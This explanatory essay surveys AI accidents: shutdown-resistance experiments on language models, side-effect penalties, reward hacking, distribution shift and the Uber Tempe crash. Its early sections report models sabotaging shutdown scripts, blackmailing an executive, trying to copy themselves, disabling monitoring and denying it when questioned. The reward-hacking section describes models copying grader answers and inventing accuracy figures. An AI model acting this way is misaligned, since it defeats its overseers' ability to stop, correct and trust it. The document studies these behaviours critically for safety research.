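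Omohundro's argument is also a reply to an objection from the psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in the MIRI essay. Pinker asked why intelligent robots would want to take over the world, since being smart is not the same as wanting something. He was right that intelligence doesn't come with any particular goal. But in an example of Bostrom's, a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi would still benefit from having more computers and from having nobody around who might turn it off.

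However, this argument describes an idealised maximiser. The program in the example represents its own shutdown, estimates how likely it is, can identify a way to prevent it, and chooses actions only to maximise its expected score. Most programs fail to meet at least one of these conditions. Neither the Therac-25's software nor the pricing programs on Amazon could represent being switched off. A language model gets its behaviour from imitating text and from several kinds of later training, and it may follow an instruction to stop just because training has made it likely to follow instructions. Experiments are needed to determine whether such a model behaves like Omohundro's maximiser.

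### Tests on language models

Chin reviews three sets of tests on *agents*, systems that choose and carry out a series of actions. The agents tested were language models with access to tools. Each set of tests gave the agent a reason to avoid being shut down or replaced, and the means to act on it.

Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, gave models a series of mathematics problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut them down. OpenAI's o3 rewrote or disabled the script in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when it did. Palisade later used clearer instructions that put allowing the shutdown above everything else. Interference fell but did not vanish in most models, and xAI's Grok 4 still interfered about 90 percent of the time. Models also interfered more often when Palisade told them they would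 never run again.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put 16 models from several companies in charge of a fictional firm's e-mail. In one scenario, the e-mails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon and was having an affair. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to expose him. An instruction not to blackmail anyone made these threats less common but did not stop them.

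Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gave OpenAI's o1 a strongly worded goal and let it find messages suggesting that a new model would replace it. In about 2 percent of tests, o1 tried to copy itself and interfere with the replacement. In about 5 percent of tests, it tried to disable its monitoring system. Without the strongly worded goal, it did so in less than 1 percent of tests.

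These results show that a language model can act to prevent its own shutdown. They do not show how often one would do so in ordinary use, because the experimenters built the scenarios to provoke the behaviour. Anthropic had removed the less harmful options and reported that it had not seen such blackmail in real use. Apollo was testing what o1 could do and did not claim that it normally behaves this way. Chin stresses that three organisations reached similar results by different methods. This makes a fluke less likely, but all three used scenarios built to provoke the behaviour, which is the main limit on the conclusion.

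The most systematic assessment, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), examines 19 studies of eight properties that might help a system escape human control, including self-preservation. Three of the researchers independently rated each study on whether it measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole of that property, and whether its findings would carry over to real use. The paper classes the evidence for self-preservation as "weakly plausible" because it consisted of few studies, narrow experiments or both. None of the 19 studies rated well on carrying over to real use.

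Uuk and colleagues use "weakly plausible" to grade the quality and direction of the evidence, so it does not mean "unlikely". The rating was weak even though they selected studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking positive results. But they covered only systems available up to mid-2025, and more capable ones have appeared since. They also point out that researchers may never get realistic evidence about the most dangerous behaviour, because a responsible laboratory would not let a model escape to see whether it could. The evidence might therefore be weak whether the danger is large or small, at least until something goes wrong outside a laboratory.

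The cause is uncertain even in the laboratory. Palisade suggested that the behaviour may come from training on mathematics and programming problems. Such training mainly rewards correct answers, so it may also reward getting around obstacles. If so, o3 disabled the script much as it would have worked around a missing file.

### How an investigator could tell the difference

Ten minutes before an administrator's scheduled shutdown, a company's agent that is processing 500 invoices might edit the shutdown script so that it no longer works. Nobody at the company wanted this, so any resulting harm would be an accident in the sense used here, even if the agent was protecting itself. But the company would need to know why it happened, because the remedy depends on the cause. The agent may have mistaken the script for broken code and tried to repair it. It may have disabled the script to finish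 the invoices. Or training may have left it with a tendency to keep itself running, whatever its task.

Asking the agent is unlikely to settle the matter. When Apollo's researchers questioned o1 about what it had done, it denied the action or gave a different explanation in 99 percent of cases. A better method is to run the same scenario many times, change one thing at a time and see whether the behaviour changes with it. The three explanations predict different results:

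| What the investigator changes | If the agent mistook the script for broken code | If it was protecting the task | If it tends to protect itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| The objective: another agent will finish the invoices after noon | It still edits the script | It leaves the script alone | It still edits the script |
| The instructions: a note explains the script and says that it takes priority | It leaves the script alone | It edits less often, if it gives the note enough weight | It edits less often, if it gives the note enough weight |
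| The threat: the script will delete the invoices at noon but leave the agent running | It still edits the script | It still edits the script | It leaves the script alone |

No single row is enough to establish why a model resisted shutdown. When Palisade told o3 to allow the shutdown, interference fell from 79 runs to 7. This suggests that most of the interference did not reflect a fixed determination to keep running, but either a misunderstanding or a model weighing its task against its instructions could explain the drop. Models resisted more when told they would never run again, which looks more like self-protection. But a model that will never run again will also never finish its task, and the phrase may have evoked stories about machines that fight for their lives. To separate these possibilities, Palisade would have to tell the model that it will never run again and that something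 else will certainly complete the work.

In its blackmail study, Anthropic tested the threat of replacement without any conflict over the model's goals, and a conflict over goals without any threat of replacement. For some models, either was enough to lead to blackmail. This is evidence that the assigned task alone does not explain the behaviour, at least for those models. It does not show that they valued their own existence, since a model trained on a lot of fiction might produce the same behaviour by continuing a familiar plot.

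Testing every combination of the three changes takes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of the scenario, or 800 runs at 100 runs each. The investigator should also vary how realistic the scenario looks. In Anthropic's tests, Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when it treated the situation as real in its written reasoning than when it treated it as a test. If an agent behaves well in all 800 runs because it has recognised a test, the investigator learns little from them about what it did at ten to twelve.

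Suppose the agent kept editing the script after every change except the one that removed the threat to itself. The company would have good evidence that the model tends to protect itself, and should probably stop using it for long unsupervised jobs. It would still have no evidence that the model feels anything, since a robot following the drive formula could pass the same test.

The method works only if someone has kept the model, its instructions and a copy of the files it was working on. Keeping these records is harder when agents act on other people's computers, as they did in the incidents of 2026. With the records, an investigator can rerun the ten minutes before noon as often as she likes, which nobody can do for the afternoon of 6 May 2010.

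## Accidents in systems that learn, from 2016

An engineer could look up the faulty variable in the Therac-25's code, but a company can't look up why its language model edited a shutdown script, because nobody wrote that behaviour. The designers of a learning system supply an objective and data or a simulated world to practise in, and a search procedure finds the behaviour. The procedure runs the program, measures its score, changes the program's internal numbers slightly in a way that should raise the score, and repeats this many times.

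Arthur Samuel's checkers program did this on a small scale, but Samuel chose the features it weighed. A modern network has millions or billions of adjustable numbers, few of which mean anything on their own. Search also makes omissions more dangerous. A programmer who forgot to mention the vase might still write a route around it out of habit, but a search procedure keeps whatever scores best.

### The five problems of 2016

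*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the source of the robot with a box and a vase in its path, turned such accidents into a research programme. Its six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They thought that public discussion of accidents dwelt too much on superintelligent machines and had become needlessly speculative, so they chose problems that researchers could study in existing systems. They sorted these by where the error enters:

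| Where the error enters | Problem | How it could affect a cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| The objective is wrong | Side effects | It knocks over a vase because that is quicker |
| The objective is wrong | Reward hacking | It earns points for using bleach, so it pours bleach down the drain |
| The objective is right but too expensive to check often | Scalable oversight | It throws out a stray phone along with the sweet wrappers, because nobody has time to judge every item |
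| The objective is right but the learning goes wrong | Safe exploration | It tries a wet mop on an electrical outlet |
| The objective is right but the learning goes wrong | Distribution shift | It cleans a factory floor by methods that were safe only in an office |

Accidents with different causes need different remedies. More varied training data might help the robot on the factory floor, but it would not protect the vase, because there the objective itself is wrong. Amodei and colleagues point out that a wrong objective leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data".

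"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed experiments for each problem it described. For side effects, it suggested a toy world with a simple goal and vases rearranged every round, to test whether a program could learn to avoid obstacles it had not been told about. Within two years, researchers were testing remedies in similar small worlds.

### The price of a vase

Suppose that the delivery robot earns 10 points for a delivery and loses 1 point for each step. The path through the vase takes four steps and the path around it takes six:

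through the vase: 10 − 4 = 6

around the vase: 10 − 6 = 4

A robot that tries both paths often enough will settle on the one through the vase. If the designer subtracts λ points for a broken vase, that path is worth 6 − λ, and the robot goes around once λ exceeds 2. A penalty of 1 is too small to stop the robot from breaking the vase.

The right penalty also depends on the building. A penalty of 3 is enough here, because the direct path is then worth 3 points and the detour 4. But if someone locks a door and the detour grows to eight steps, the detour is worth only 2 points, and the robot drives through the vase again. A penalty for breaking vases, whatever its size, also doesn't stop the robot from breaking other things.

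### Penalties for harm that nobody listed

A more general approach is to charge the robot for closing off possibilities. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the robot this total reward at each step:

r − β × d(s; s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the present state of the world, and s′ is a *baseline*, another state to compare it with. The function d measures how far the present state falls short of the baseline, and β sets how much that counts. Their measure, *relative reachability*, is:

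d(s; s′) = (1/N) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over all N possible states x. R(s; x) is how easily the robot can get from s to x. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the robot can get there and 0 if it cannot. Because of the "max", the formula penalizes the robot for losing possibilities but does not reward it for gaining new ones.

In a building with one vase, the states come in pairs that differ only in whether the vase is intact. The robot can reach every state before the collision but only the half with a broken vase afterwards, so d = 1/2. If this penalty applies once, the robot takes the six-step path when β/2 exceeds 2, which means β exceeds 4. The formula would also penalize burning out a socket, because it has no term specific to vases.

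An older penalty depended only on whether the robot could still return to the baseline. Any irreversible act triggered the full penalty, so a robot that had broken one vase could break a hundred more without adding to it. Relative reachability improves on this by penalising every breakage, but the added penalty shrinks quickly. In a room full of vases, each either intact or broken, every breakage halves the number of reachable states. The first adds 1/2 to the penalty, the second 1/4 and the eleventh about 0.0005. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others. That would help, but somebody would have to choose the weights or collect human judgements to learn them from.

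A related method, *attainable utility preservation*, measures lost abilities instead of lost states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the robot a set of auxiliary objectives that it does not pursue. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the robot could still earn on objective i, with later rewards discounted, if it took action a now and then did its best. The penalty adds up how much the action changes these values compared with doing nothing:

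penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

The robot then maximises:

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s), where scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

Suppose there are three auxiliary objectives: keeping flowers in the vase, reaching the far end of the corridor and keeping the floor dry. If the robot waits, it could still earn 8, 6 and 6 on them. These add up to 20, which is the scale. If it hits the vase, the values become 0, 7 and 5. The changes are 8, 1 and 1, so the penalty is 10 and the robot loses λ × 10/20. If we ignore the small penalties for ordinary movement, the robot goes around the vase when λ exceeds 4.

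The designer does not have to foresee the specific harm. Turner and colleagues generated their auxiliary objectives at random, and in one of the small worlds they tested, five were enough to keep the agent from pushing a crate into a corner where it would be stuck. They attribute this to overlap between the abilities that different goals require. A crate stuck in a corner interferes with almost any goal that involves the crate or the space around it, so protecting the agent's ability to pursue a few arbitrary goals tends to protect the goal the designer forgot.

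The penalty counts increases in the agent's abilities as well as decreases, which matters when the agent can disable its off-switch. An agent that expects a shutdown can keep all its abilities by disabling the switch. A penalty on decreases alone does not discourage this, and the versions with that penalty did disable it. The full method, given an accurate model of the world to plan with, left the switch alone and passed all five tests. A simpler version that looked only one step ahead failed the off-switch test because the shutdown was more than one step away.

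### How a baseline can backfire

Both methods need a baseline, and a badly chosen one can lead the agent to cause new harm. An obvious choice is the state of the world when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a dish travels along a conveyor belt to a hungry diner. The agent only had to reach a certain square, and it could do so just as quickly without touching the dish. But eating the sushi would be an irreversible change from the starting state, so agents using either method took the dish off the belt and kept the diner from eating it.

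To avoid penalising an agent for changes that other people make, a designer could compare the world with what it would have been if the agent had never acted. Krakovna and colleagues tried this with a vase moving towards the end of a conveyor belt, where it would break. The agent earned 50 points for taking the vase off the belt. But the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent received a penalty at every step while the vase was intact. With several versions of the penalty, the agent rescued the vase, collected the points, and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

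The *stepwise* baseline compares the world with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalized once for each change, when it makes the change, and cannot lower its penalty by reversing a rescue. This baseline avoided both kinds of failure. The comparison has to include later effects, because a vase that the agent has just put on a belt has not broken yet.

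"Doing nothing" can also be a poor standard. If a program driving a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. Spilling coffee on the seat is no worse than the crash, so a penalty measured against the crash does not discourage it. Amodei and colleagues had noticed a similar problem with a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box.

These results come from tiny simulated worlds, and Krakovna and colleagues do not claim to have solved the problem. The exact formula compares every pair of states, which is impossible in a real building. A designer must also set β high enough to protect the vase but low enough to let a kitchen robot break eggs for an omelette. Both methods also face the difficulty that McCarthy and Hayes met in 1969. If the robot's description of the world has no entry for the vase, breaking the vase changes none of the recorded states and the penalty is zero.

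*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) addresses how to choose the weight, λ, by adjusting it while the system is running. The method comes with a mathematical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This guarantee is more useful where mistakes are small and frequent than where a single mistake is intolerable, because a low average rate still allows individual mistakes.

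Language models that operate software also cause side effects, even when they complete their tasks. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving e-mail, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2 percent of the 2,211 runs, the model did something the user had not authorised, such as contacting the wrong person. The rate rose to 38.8 percent on tasks with ambiguous instructions. Models that completed about the same share of tasks differed by a factor of 4.7 in how often they took unauthorised actions. In *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), coding agents completed over 95.1 percent of tasks on average but did so safely in only 37.0 percent. Both studies used test tasks, and *Task Success Is Not Enough* included deliberate traps, so the percentages do not apply to ordinary office work.

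Reachability would be a poor guide to many of these cases. A misdirected e-mail, for example, is harmful because of who reads it, even though the computer can still reach nearly all its other states. *Task Success Is Not Enough* therefore scores whether the user had given permission.

### From a burning boat to a forged report

A side effect damages something the objective leaves out. In *reward hacking*, a system scores well on the objective in a way that defeats the objective's purpose. The best-known case is a program that OpenAI trained in 2016 to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course and none directly for progress towards the finish. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and drove in circles to keep hitting them. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but the program scored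 about 20 percent more on average than human players.

Simulated evolution had been producing unintended solutions for years. Amodei and colleagues mention a circuit that was supposed to evolve into a timekeeper. It instead became a radio that picked up the regular signals of a nearby PC, which nobody had thought of as part of the experiment.

Amodei and colleagues argue that wrong objectives have general causes, beyond the carelessness of individual designers, and that researchers can study them. Designers often cannot measure the real goal, so they reward something visible instead, such as how little dirt a cleaning robot's camera sees. A measure may also stop tracking the goal once a system pushes hard on it, a problem economists know as Goodhart's law. For example, bleach use tracks the amount of cleaning done only as long as the robot isn't rewarded for using bleach. The reward also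 has to come from some physical device, which a capable enough system could tamper with.

The last cause was fairly theoretical in 2016, but it is easy to find in tests of language models today because the files that determine the score are often on the same computer as the task. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models long tasks, such as searching logs and preparing data, that they could complete honestly or through shortcuts. In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to search a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps. It found a file that the grading program used, copied the answers and finished in two steps. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train a classifier. It read the script that checked submissions, saw that the script never opened the classifier, and submitted an empty file and invented accuracy figures.

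These are some of the rates at which the models used such shortcuts:

| Model | Standard tasks (%) | Harder versions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| o3 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9 | 22.3 |

The harder versions offered the same shortcuts but took longer to complete without them, and all 13 models took more shortcuts on these versions. Even a measured rate of zero in a test of this size is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3 percent.

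The training method seems to affect how often a model takes shortcuts. DeepSeek-V3, which shares its basic design and initial training data with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, took them only 0.6 percent of the time. V3's later training relied mainly on imitating examples, while R1-Zero's relied on reinforcement learning, in which a program earns reward for results. Thaman notes that the two models' later training differed in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

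The average rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent when Thaman protected the grading files, checked each step and restricted what the models could read. The models completed about as many tasks as before. So a designer can remove much of the problem without changing the model, at least for shortcuts people already know about.

METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack the reward in about 80 percent of attempts at an early version of one set of programming tasks, according to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR measured the length of a task by the time a skilled person would need, and was trying to find the length at which the model succeeds half the time. The result was about 11 hours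 if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considers neither figure robust.

Averaging these numbers into one rate of reward hacking would be a mistake. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling behaviour as different as exploiting a visible test and neglecting a quality that nobody measures. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted several kinds of loophole in 21 text games and found that a model's behaviour in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another. Detection is also imperfect. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR looked for suspiciously high scores and had another model flag suspicious runs, but both methods raised many false alarms.

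Trends are hard to interpret for a similar reason. *EvilGenie* (2025), a test based on programming problems, found less reward hacking over time in Anthropic's reasoning models, but could not rule out that the behaviour had moved to harder tasks. Thaman's table shows roughly that pattern.

The only harm in most of these incidents was a false measurement, but forged accuracy figures could do more damage. If a hospital ordered the classifier and checked it only with the same script, it would receive an empty file and a report that the classifier was accurate.

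### Why a good test score is not a limit on error

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a system was trained or tested on and those it encounters in use. The Patriot battery at Dhahran faced such a shift even though it did not learn, because it was used against faster targets and for longer periods than its designers had expected. Learning adds to the problem because the training data are used to produce the system's behaviour as well as to test it.

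Even a mild shift in the data can make a classifier less accurate. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers have used for years to train and compare image classifiers. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Benjamin Recht and colleagues (2019) collected new photographs of the same 1,000 categories, following the original procedure as closely as they could. ResNet-152, a well-known network, was right about 78 percent of the time on the original test and 67 percent on the new one. Other networks typically lost 11 to 14 percentage points. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. The networks kept nearly the same ranking, so the old test was still useful for comparing them, but its scores overstated how accurate they would be on new photographs.

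A shift can take two main forms. In *covariate shift*, the mix of situations changes, as when the delivery robot moves to a building with more glass doors. In *concept shift*, the same observation comes to mean something else. If a closed door used to mean an empty office and now means a meeting, the robot may make mistakes in a corridor that looks the same as before.

Suppose that a robot makes 100 errors in 10,000 test runs. If the runs are a random sample of the situations it will meet, ordinary statistics puts its true error rate between about 0.8 and 1.2 percent. But if only a share q of its future work resembles the test, its overall error rate is:

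q × (error on familiar work) + (1 − q) × (error on unfamiliar work)

If q, the share of work that is familiar, is 0.9 and the error rate on that work is 1 percent, familiar work contributes 0.9 percentage points to the total error rate. The test doesn't measure the error rate on unfamiliar work, which could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, so the total could be between 0.9 and 10.9 percent. More tests of the same kind improve only the estimate for familiar work. In a closed environment, the designer can make q equal to 1 by sampling from every possible state, but in an open one q is a guess because nobody can list the situations that are missing.

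Using a system can also change the inputs it receives. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that in a conversation with a language model, a person's next message depends partly on the model's last answer. Even if a developer assigns a probability to every possible conversation, real conversations may not follow those probabilities. The developer also cannot rely on the system to signal when it cannot handle an input, because a model's estimates of its own uncertainty can fail under distribution shift too.

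Medicine has some of the longest experience with this. *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports that models trained on health records routinely do much worse at a new institution. According to *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025), researchers tried several leading remedies, and none improved predictions of deaths in hospital when a model moved between hospitals. The usual precaution is to test the model at the new hospital first. But *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) found that errors grew as patients became less like those at the original hospitals, so a model with a poor overall score at a new hospital may still be reliable for the patients most like the original ones. Using similarity to bound the error requires knowing in advance which differences between patients matter.

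### What the technical framing leaves out

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, looked for real cases of three of the five problems and found that the technical fault was seldom the most important factor. Their cases for safe exploration were two fatal crashes, one involving an Uber test car and the other a Tesla. In both, American investigators emphasised poor safeguards around the driver.

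Raji and Dobbe's example of a side effect is a lawsuit against Netflix. The company had run a public contest to improve its film recommendations, and customers complained that the contest exposed their private viewing records. The harm came from a decision about data rather than from the recommendations, so no penalty on the program's actions could have prevented it. Raji and Dobbe object that calling side effects unintended assumes well-meaning designers, when a company may know about a harm and accept it because it falls on other people.

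Their example for scalable oversight is IBM's Watson, in which a cancer centre in Houston invested $62 million over five years. Privacy law prevented the system from using patient records, so it learned from guidelines and journal articles, and its advice was often too general to use. It also adapted poorly to new evidence. In 2018, American regulators approved a new cancer drug on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their guidelines for lung cancer, but four cases were too few to change Watson's predictions. The centre had already given up on the project, so this does not explain why it failed there, but it shows how a method that learns from many examples can miss a change that experts recognise from a few.

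These cases were chosen to illustrate an argument, and there are too few of them to show how often institutions are the main cause. Two come from crash investigators, whose job includes examining organisations. Still, the argument is consistent with what happened at AECL and Knight Capital, where nobody acted on the warnings they received.

Other critics object to the word "accident" because it suggests a one-off departure from a system's normal behaviour. When a robot has the wrong objective, the harm it does is part of its normal behaviour. It will break every vase on its shortest path until somebody changes the objective, and the fault is present even when the path is clear.

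The complaint is fair as a criticism of the word "accident" but weak as a criticism of the research. Side effects and reward hacking are lasting faults by definition, since Amodei and colleagues chose them as errors that perfect learning would not remove. Safety engineers already distinguish a hazard, which is a lasting condition, from an accident, which is an event, and they use methods such as STPA to look for hazards before anyone is hurt. The word does more harm outside the field, where a company can describe a recurring fault as a series of unfortunate accidents.

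Raji and Dobbe's criticism goes deeper, but the technical work is still needed. Amodei and colleagues never offered their methods as a substitute for testing or for thinking through how each system might fail. A technical safeguard can protect people even in a badly run institution, as the Therac-20's interlocks did when nobody knew about the bug. In Thaman's experiment, ordinary protections removed most of the reward hacking. Thaman also notes that public tests of language models rarely include these protections, although they are technically straightforward. The experiment was needed to show how well the protections work, but an organisation still has to decide to install them.

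The vase calculation involves both kinds of work. We can calculate that the robot goes around the vase once λ exceeds 2, but the calculation doesn't settle who sets λ or whether the vases' owners have any say.

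## Driverless cars on public roads, from 2018

Researchers have measured the accidents of learned systems better on roads than in any other open environment. Calculating an accident rate requires knowing how many accidents happened and how much the system was used, and for cars both numbers often exist. The best-documented accident happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, when a test car running Uber's driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the accident from the car's data. The software had reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

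### Tempe, second by second

The car was a modified Volvo with an operator behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. It detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and the goal typical of its class. For instance, a vehicle in a traffic lane usually continues along the lane.

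| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
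| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software detects an emergency and holds back from braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | The operator takes the wheel |

Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the woman's earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Successive positions one, two and three metres from the kerb show that an object is crossing the road, but the last position alone does not. The software therefore predicted that she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software predicted that she would continue along her lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. Neither prediction put her in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before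 the impact.

At 1.2 seconds the car was doing 43 mph, or 19.3 metres a second, and had about 22 metres left. To stop in that distance it had to slow down at:

19.3² ÷ (2 × 22) ≈ 8.5 metres per second squared

Police tests showed that the car could brake at about 9 m/s², but Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 m/s². When an emergency required more than the software's braking limits allowed, the software did nothing for one second, so that it could check for a false alarm or the operator could take over, but it did not warn her. If it still could not avoid the crash within those limits, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

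If the car had braked at 7 m/s² from the start of the one-second delay, with full force available immediately, its speed at impact would have been about 18 mph instead of 39 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could increase, and at that limit the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². Removing the delay alone would therefore have helped only a little.

Uber's software was designed on the false assumption that people cross roads at crosswalks. It never assigned the goal of crossing to a person away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from the person's movement, but only if it kept recognising them as a pedestrian. Uber's staff knew that people crossed elsewhere. The company trained its operators with motorised dummies that stepped into the road, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers.

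### One person's attention

Uber relied on the operator to compensate for the software's limitations. She was streaming a television show on her phone, looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again about one second before it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, Arizona's weak oversight and Uber's "inadequate safety culture."

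People are very poor at watching for rare failures in an automated system, and they tend to get worse as the system improves. Uber had made the job harder about five months earlier by cutting the number of operators in each car from two to one. A camera filmed the operator. Supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, even though their checks over the previous year had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. The division had over 1,000 employees but no dedicated safety manager.

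Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, using 20 variations in how the woman walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in British track tests with a dummy, the standard car also either avoided the collision or slowed down a lot.

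Each of Uber's decisions had a technical or practical reason, but together they left one person's attention as the main protection against software mistakes. After the crash, Uber solved the radar problem, restored the second operator, and changed the software to keep an object's movement history when its classification changed and to account for jaywalking. In Uber's own simulation, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

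### Hazards without a malfunction

The car in Tempe had no broken parts. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) that engineers usually call ISO 21448, deals with hazards that can arise even when nothing is broken. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in a car's electronics and software and, unlike ISO 21448, assumes that the intended function is safe.

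The ISO standard distinguishes two kinds of inadequacy. An *insufficiency of specification* is a gap in what the designers asked for, such as Uber's failure to provide for jaywalkers. A *performance insufficiency* is a technical limitation, such as the software's inability to recognise a person beside a bicycle. Neither causes harm until a *triggering condition* occurs, which in Tempe was somebody walking a bicycle across the road in the middle of a block. Under the standard, designers should also plan for foreseeable misuse, including a driver who stops paying attention. The standard did not bind Uber, since it came out four years after the crash and applies to cars in series production.

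ISO 21448 sorts situations by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Known hazardous situations are easier to deal with, because developers can improve the car or restrict when and where it drives, for example by keeping it off the road in snow. Developers have to search for unknown hazardous situations through simulation, track tests and long periods of driving, and can then deal with the ones they find in the same way. The aim is to make both hazardous groups small enough that the remaining risk is acceptable.

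The crash in Tempe shows that it can be hard to say whether a hazard was known. The people who trained Uber's operators knew that jaywalking was a hazard, but the software was not ready for it. It is less certain whether anyone at Uber had foreseen what would happen when the software kept changing its classification of a jaywalker. The fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, and most of its 37 earlier crashes and incidents were other drivers hitting the test cars, which revealed little about this flaw.

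Hazards in a poor driving system show up quickly. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested the open-source system Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a track in Michigan. It crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver, and the tests uncovered unsafe situations that nobody had known about. Developers have far fewer chances to learn from a system that crashes once in several million miles. They can use the miles driven so far to put an upper limit on its accident rate, but they cannot count the hazards they have not found.

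### How many miles a safety claim needs

Suppose that fatal accidents happen independently of one another, at a constant rate of r per mile. The chance of having none in m miles is e^(−rm). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5 percent:

e^(−rm) = 0.05

rm = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3

r ≈ 3/m

This is the *rule of three*. After m miles without a death, the upper 95 percent limit on the death rate is about 3/m. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, a study from the RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so matching them takes:

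3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover the required distance of about 275 million miles. If one death occurs in that time, the 3 in the calculation becomes 4.74 and the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

Even 275 million miles without a death would only show that the cars' death rate was probably no worse than that of human drivers. Measuring the rate to within 20 percent would take about 96 deaths, because the margin of error is roughly 1.96/√96 = 0.20. At the human rate, 96 deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show that the cars were safe, in terms of deaths and injuries, before they went on sale. Less severe accidents are easier to study because they are more common. If human drivers have 0.21 serious-injury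 crashes per million miles, about 14 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars were probably no worse on that measure.

The calculation also assumes that the rate stays constant, but new software may change it. Suppose a company drives 250 million miles without a death and then replaces its software. If it counts only the new version's miles, the upper limit after another 25 million miles without a death is 12 deaths per 100 million miles, eleven times the human rate. Ignoring the old miles is probably too strict for a small update. But even a small update can change what a car does in a rare situation, and the old miles don't show whether it has.

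A new city raises the same problem through distribution shift, since its streets, weather and drivers may differ from those the company has tested. Insurers have a method for such cases, which *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies to driverless cars. In its simplest form, credibility weighting combines two records:

estimated rate = z × local rate + (1 − z) × rate elsewhere

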